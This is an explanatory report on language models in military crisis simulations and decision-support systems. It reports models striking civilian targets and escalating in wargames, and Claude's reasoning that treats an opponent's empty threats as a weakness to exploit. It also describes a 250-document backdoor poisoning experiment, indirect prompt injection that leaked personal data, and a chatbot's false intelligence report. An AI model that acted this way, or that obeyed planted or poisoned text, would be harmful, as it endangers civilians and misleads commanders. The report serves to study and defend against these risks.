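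A larger experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would run four versions of one crisis, independently varying whether one side has orders to settle the dispute on its own terms and whether players choose moves from a list or write their own. About 40 games of each version would be enough to distinguish reliably between nuclear use in 20% of games and in 50%. If the orders are responsible, nuclear use should be higher with them whether players choose their moves from a list or write them.

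To test the effect of training texts, the researchers could train one copy of a model on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then have both copies play all four versions. Both explanations may be partly right, since orders could determine whether a model tries to win while its training texts influence how it tries.

### Choosing unlawful targets

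In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the game by Rivera and colleagues to study which targets language models choose to bomb in a conventional war. In each of 30 games per model, six countries, all run by that model, fought an air war for 14 turns. Their options included strikes on five military targets, five civilian ones such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use ones such as a bridge. International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian targets.

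| Model | Games with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a game, so even LLaMA-3.1 was unlikely to choose a civilian target with any one action. But a single attack on a hospital is grave, and a model that makes many decisions has many chances to order one. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure based on past attacks, and the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

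The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. No human officers played the game for comparison. The experiment also did not test whether an opponent could provoke such strikes. If an opponent could, that would be a serious weakness in the models.

### What an opponent could gain

Inconsistency alone is of little use to an opponent. If a model gives different answers to the same prompt, the opponent cannot choose which answer the model gives, and the randomness makes the model harder to predict. A change to the prompt that reliably shifts the model's answers in one direction is much more useful.

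Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek-V3.2 then recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. Which country the models were advising mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

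An opponent can send messages that make a crisis sound more desperate, though it cannot change which country a model is advising. Anyone who can query the model can test different wordings in advance. Reliably detecting a shift of 8 points takes roughly 400 answers to each of two wordings, and these are easy to collect from a commercial model. However, the sentences in the benchmark were part of the scenario, and a model may give less weight to the same words from an enemy.

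An opponent can sometimes benefit from a model's restraint. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches without a deadline against other models because it held back, and Claude's private reasoning described GPT-5.2's empty threats as a weakness to exploit. An opponent might do best to reassure such a model that there is plenty of time, then take territory in small steps.

Payne's matches come closest to showing one player manipulating another, but they don't test exploitability, because nobody trained either model to find the other's weaknesses. Claude may also have succeeded by escalating further than its opponents, which the scoring rewarded, rather than by deceiving them. None of the experiments described here tested exploitability directly, which would require holding one model fixed, letting an attacker try thousands of messages on it, and then comparing the best of them with ordinary messages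 in new games.

The attacker would also need to practise on the right model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than those tested here, and Meta had replaced Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with Llama 4 by the time of the 2026 benchmark. Results may not carry over from one version to the next. In the experiments by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5's escalation score was about twice GPT-4's. Jensen and colleagues add that a model may behave differently once someone adds instructions, documents and tools, as armed forces do in the systems they use.

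## Attacks on the decision aids that armed forces use

The crises in those experiments were imaginary, but armed forces already use AI, including language models, to analyse real intelligence and suggest targets. This software is usually called a decision-support system. A person still makes the decision, so an opponent who attacks the software must also persuade the user to accept a false result.

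### From sensor data to targets

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how early versions followed hand-built decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Some neural networks find tanks, aircraft and soldiers in images, and others search radar signals, intercepted calls and social media for useful information. Language models can turn the results into a briefing. A system may also propose several courses of action and rank them.

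The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military used Maven for targeting decisions in the war with Iran. According to Air Force Times, targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of that war, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

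Another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, draws on many kinds of data, including satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' tracking signals and social media posts, according to Wood and colleagues. Its models track objects in images and search text for hostile actors, their locations and their intentions. Users can ask questions in plain English and set conditions that trigger an alert. Much of this description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it.

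An opponent could interfere at several points between the data and the commander. Dominika Kunertova's Atlantic Council report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* covers most of the routes in this table.

| Point of attack | What an opponent could do | What the opponent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant examples that teach the model a hidden error | A way to get material into the data before training |
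| Live sensor feeds | Jam sensors or show them decoys | Equipment near the sensors or their targets |
| Open-source material | Publish forged documents or fake images | A rough idea of what the system reads |
| Model | Steal the weights and use them to design false inputs | Spies or hackers |
| Network | Cut cables, disable relays or damage data centres | Physical or electronic access |

If the network fails, users will probably notice and can return to older methods, provided they still practise them. The other attacks could make a system give wrong answers while it seems to work normally.

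Homeland Security Newswire notes that decision aids generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. But each added source gives attackers another way to insert false information. An attack may also cause harm beyond its intended target, because civilian systems may use the same data.

### Poisoning a model before it enters service

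The Taiwanese proposal to pollute Chinese military data did not explain how the false data would get into a program's training set. This step is easier with language models because their developers train them partly on public web pages, which anyone can write.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested how many planted documents such an attack requires. Putting the trigger word "sudo" into only 250 training documents taught a language model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the word.

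ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that the attack worked equally well on models of different sizes. Larger models train on more clean text, so the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 would be one in four million, and a developer would struggle to find them by inspection.

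Gibberish would do little harm in a military headquarters, because the user would see at once that something was wrong. A serious attacker would want a believable false answer, such as a warship identified as a tanker, which the experiment did not test. The planted behaviour would also have to survive any later training, and the trigger would have to appear in something the system reads. The experiment shows that a simple hidden behaviour is easy to plant, but not how hard it would be to plant one that is useful to an attacker.

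The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to commercial language models. Anyone who poisoned such a model before its release could affect both military and civilian users without breaking into a military network.

### Misleading a system in use

An attacker can also target a system already in use by placing instructions in a document or image that it will process, a technique called indirect prompt injection. ExecutiveGov cites experiments in which researchers used it against OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In one, ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account. A military assistant that reads captured documents or foreign websites would face the same risk, which would be greater if it could also send messages or operate other software.

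Attacks on image recognition may be less practical than laboratory results suggest. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from US military AI. They judged many infeasible in real operations, because the attacker would have to know too much about the system and had no practical way to deliver the false input. Older forms of deception can be easier. An army can hide a tank under a camouflage net without knowing anything about the enemy's network.

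This supports the doubts about whether a real enemy could alter every pixel of a commander's map, as researchers did in the simulated battles. But Zhang and colleagues studied hidden objects rather than planted text, and they published before language models were widely used in military offices. An attacker can plant text by writing a misleading web page, which requires neither the model's weights nor access to a sensor.

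### The Chinese merchant ship

A false answer from a chatbot has already nearly led to the armed boarding of a ship. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

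The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes CNN's findings, which came from four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into an intelligence report and sent it out.

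Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the claim about the cargo had come from a chatbot, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The published accounts describe an error by the chatbot and a failure to check it. None reports tampering with the manifest, the signals intelligence or the model, so as far as is publicly known, no attacker caused the error.

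CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The distinction may matter little, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Homeland Security Newswire describes the supposed components as bound for Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination or its real cargo. The claim that AI "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding would probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but China might not have responded with force.

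The episode still shows how an attack could work. Shipping companies and their customers supply the information in a manifest, so someone who wanted a clash between the United States and China could falsify one. A false manifest might deceive a human analyst too, but here the analyst's second use of AI removed a warning sign by making the finished report look like any other. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

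Research on other users suggests that the analyst's mistake was not unusual. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on an answer even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Both problems help an attacker, because a false answer only has to convince a hurried reader.

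A much deadlier error in the same war also seems to have happened without enemy interference. In late February 2026, a US missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. Air Force Times cites preliminary findings, first reported by CNN, that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that investigators found two central failures, a missed analyst's note and military systems that did not share information with each other. An opponent could try to cause similar errors by deleting a correction or stopping a database from updating, and the result might look like ordinary neglect.

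### Strategic risks of attacks on military AI

Governments may therefore struggle to tell an attack from a fault, a problem central to RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026). The research institute's European branch carried out the study for the British foreign ministry and published it on 29 September 2026. It examines how attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a companion study on command and control, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

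The researchers analysed five scenarios. This method can reveal ways an attack might lead to a crisis, but it cannot measure how likely each one is.

RAND's first concern is that allies and enemies may doubt Britain's ability to defend itself if they believe that someone could disable or mislead its military AI. The belief alone can create this doubt, so exaggerating the danger can also do harm. RAND also finds that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first or takes the offensive.

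The evidence from Go is mixed on this point. New attackers kept beating the defended programs, but in the nine-round experiment they took far more computation to train than the defences did. A military attacker would usually have less access to its target than the Go researchers had to theirs, though a single success might be enough.

RAND's account of mistrust starts from the fact that AI systems fail even when no one interferes with them. Suppose a country's systems make 100 serious errors a year by accident and an enemy causes one more. If nothing else is known about an error, the chance that the enemy caused it is about 1%. Suppose also that the enemy always attacks during a crisis, and that the crisis lasts one week of that year. About two of the accidental errors will fall in that week. The chance that the enemy caused any one error that week then rises to about one in three, so a government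 that treated every such error as hostile would still be wrong most of the time.

Investigators can also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, because an enemy can hide an attack among such faults. Even if they prove that someone interfered, they may not know who. RAND warns that wider access to the necessary tools will let groups other than states carry out attacks, which adds to the list of suspects.

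Escalation is most dangerous where conventional and nuclear forces share communications and command systems. An attacker who intends to disrupt only conventional operations might also disable part of the nuclear system, and the victim could take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. A language model advising the victim might increase the danger, because such models often escalated in simulated crises, but this depends heavily on the model's instructions.

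RAND recommends six actions:

- Include attacks on AI in international discussions of AI governance.
- Share information about threats and incidents with allies.
- Review every significant incident to find its causes and effects.
- Build expertise across foreign policy, defence, security, cyber and AI organisations.
- Make military AI and critical infrastructure more robust, with recovery plans and fallback options.
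- Agree red lines and possible responses in advance, and keep channels open to rivals.

To distinguish an attack from a fault, investigators in the proposed reviews would need good records of which data a system received, which version of the model processed them and what it produced. One obstacle, according to the companion study, is that civilian companies own much of the computing and communications infrastructure that armed forces use, which puts it outside the forces' direct control.

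### Is the vulnerability new?

The Atlantic Council report reaches a less alarming conclusion than RAND's study, arguing that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. AI does change the consequences of an attack, because a force that depends on it may lose its ability to see, decide and act under pressure. The speed and opacity of AI also leave more room for human error.

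Kunertova's team worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, using expert interviews, a private workshop and imagined futures. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to a large drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and thought it politically unacceptable for NATO to use a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse. Kunertova concludes that escalation depends more on the damage and casualties than on whether the attacker used AI.

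The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* takes the opposite view, that AI systems are vulnerable in ways that traditional military platforms are not. The two sides may be describing different parts of an attack. Espionage, jamming, forged documents and feeding lies to an enemy's intelligence service are all old. Publishing 250 web pages for a model to train on is a similar way of getting false information to a victim, but its effect is new, because it can give the model a hidden fault that a conventional radar could not acquire this way.

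The disagreement affects what armed forces should do. Good security and reliable power supplies may greatly reduce ordinary cyber risks, as they do in the most manageable of Kunertova's futures, but security cannot remove any weaknesses in the trained models themselves. The European Leadership Network adds that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, as happened to KataGo after nine rounds of retraining.

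Both RAND and the Atlantic Council recommend keeping an alternative to the main system. Kunertova wants NATO to maintain secondary systems for passing information and to rehearse using them. This would help against many kinds of attack, provided someone realises the main system has gone wrong. Kunertova considers people more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, because they fall for phishing, share biases and may lose skills they hand over to machines.

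### When an exercise looks like a war

False data can also come from a country's own training exercises. On 9 November 1979, someone at the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario to outside units. Air-defence aircraft took off in response. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, citing a US diplomatic account from the time, says built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

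The article, from October 2026, describes how AI could cause a similar mistake when an exercise includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the event, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. At some point, the label marking the event as fictional disappears. An officer then receives three documents that seem to confirm each other, although all three come from the same invented event.

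Repetition of this kind can be very misleading. If three reports each have a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance that all three are false is one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in ten if two merely repeat the first. A human who approves the response will not correct the error without checking where the reports came from.

Armed forces have begun to use AI in exercises. In October 2026, the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested AI planning tools with British and Polish partners. NATO staff had also used AI in September to write exercise material. No reports from the Army test or from NATO's large STEADFAST DUEL exercise, which ended that month, described AI causing fictional events to enter real operations.

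Eurasia Review proposes three safeguards. Every summary and export of a fictional event should record that event's origin. AI agents used in training should have permissions that expire and do not allow them to issue real orders. Exercise directors should test these barriers by removing a label, replaying an old briefing or sending a simulated order towards a protected system, and then measure what the barriers blocked, what reached a person and how quickly staff regained control.

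The same measures would make some attacks harder. An enemy who copied a realistic exercise report could try to pass it off as real, and a label recording its origin would help to expose it. But that works only if the enemy cannot forge or delete the label, so it needs protection such as a digital signature. The proposed tests also check whether the barriers survive mistakes, whereas an attacker would look for a route where nobody checks the labels.

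### Official testing

DARPA, the agency behind the AlphaDogfight Trials, has funded research on attacks against AI. Its GARD programme, which began in 2019, developed defences against deceptive inputs and public tools for testing those defences. A newer programme, SABER, aims to create a red team for battlefield AI, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team is meant to combine physical tricks, cyberattacks and electronic warfare with attacks on the models themselves.

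Combining attack methods, as SABER does, is closer to real conditions than changing pixels in a simulator, because a real enemy can combine them too. But SABER concentrates on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. A red team for an intelligence chatbot would need different skills, such as forging plausible documents, and would have to include the analysts who use the chatbot.

US rules have a similar gap. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing to show that a weapon will work against opponents who adapt and take practical countermeasures. But the directive governs weapons, so software that only recommends a target to a person falls largely outside it. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners issued guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance treats data as a critical part of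 the supply chain throughout a system's life.

The Pentagon is trying to spread AI quickly. Its January 2026 strategy calls for giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every classification level. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises traceability and testing, but does not require the exercise test that Eurasia Review proposes.

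### Evidence of real attacks

None of these studies and news reports documents a successful attack on the model or training data of a military decision aid in service. RAND and the Atlantic Council rely on scenarios, and the two best-known failures from the Iran war can be explained without enemy involvement.

The lack of public reports of such attacks is only weak evidence that they have not happened. A successful attacker would want to keep the method secret so as to reuse it, and the victim would have reasons to hide the damage. Some victims may also have mistaken an attack for a fault.

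There is much better evidence of interference with the information these systems use. Kunertova points to the jamming of satellite navigation and communications in Russia's war in Ukraine. Such jamming can deprive a decision aid of data or give it false positions, although it also harms forces without AI.

The clearest case involving open-source material comes from civilian chatbots. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described how the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. Military staff now use commercial models too, but neither finding shows that the network's material influenced a military decision.
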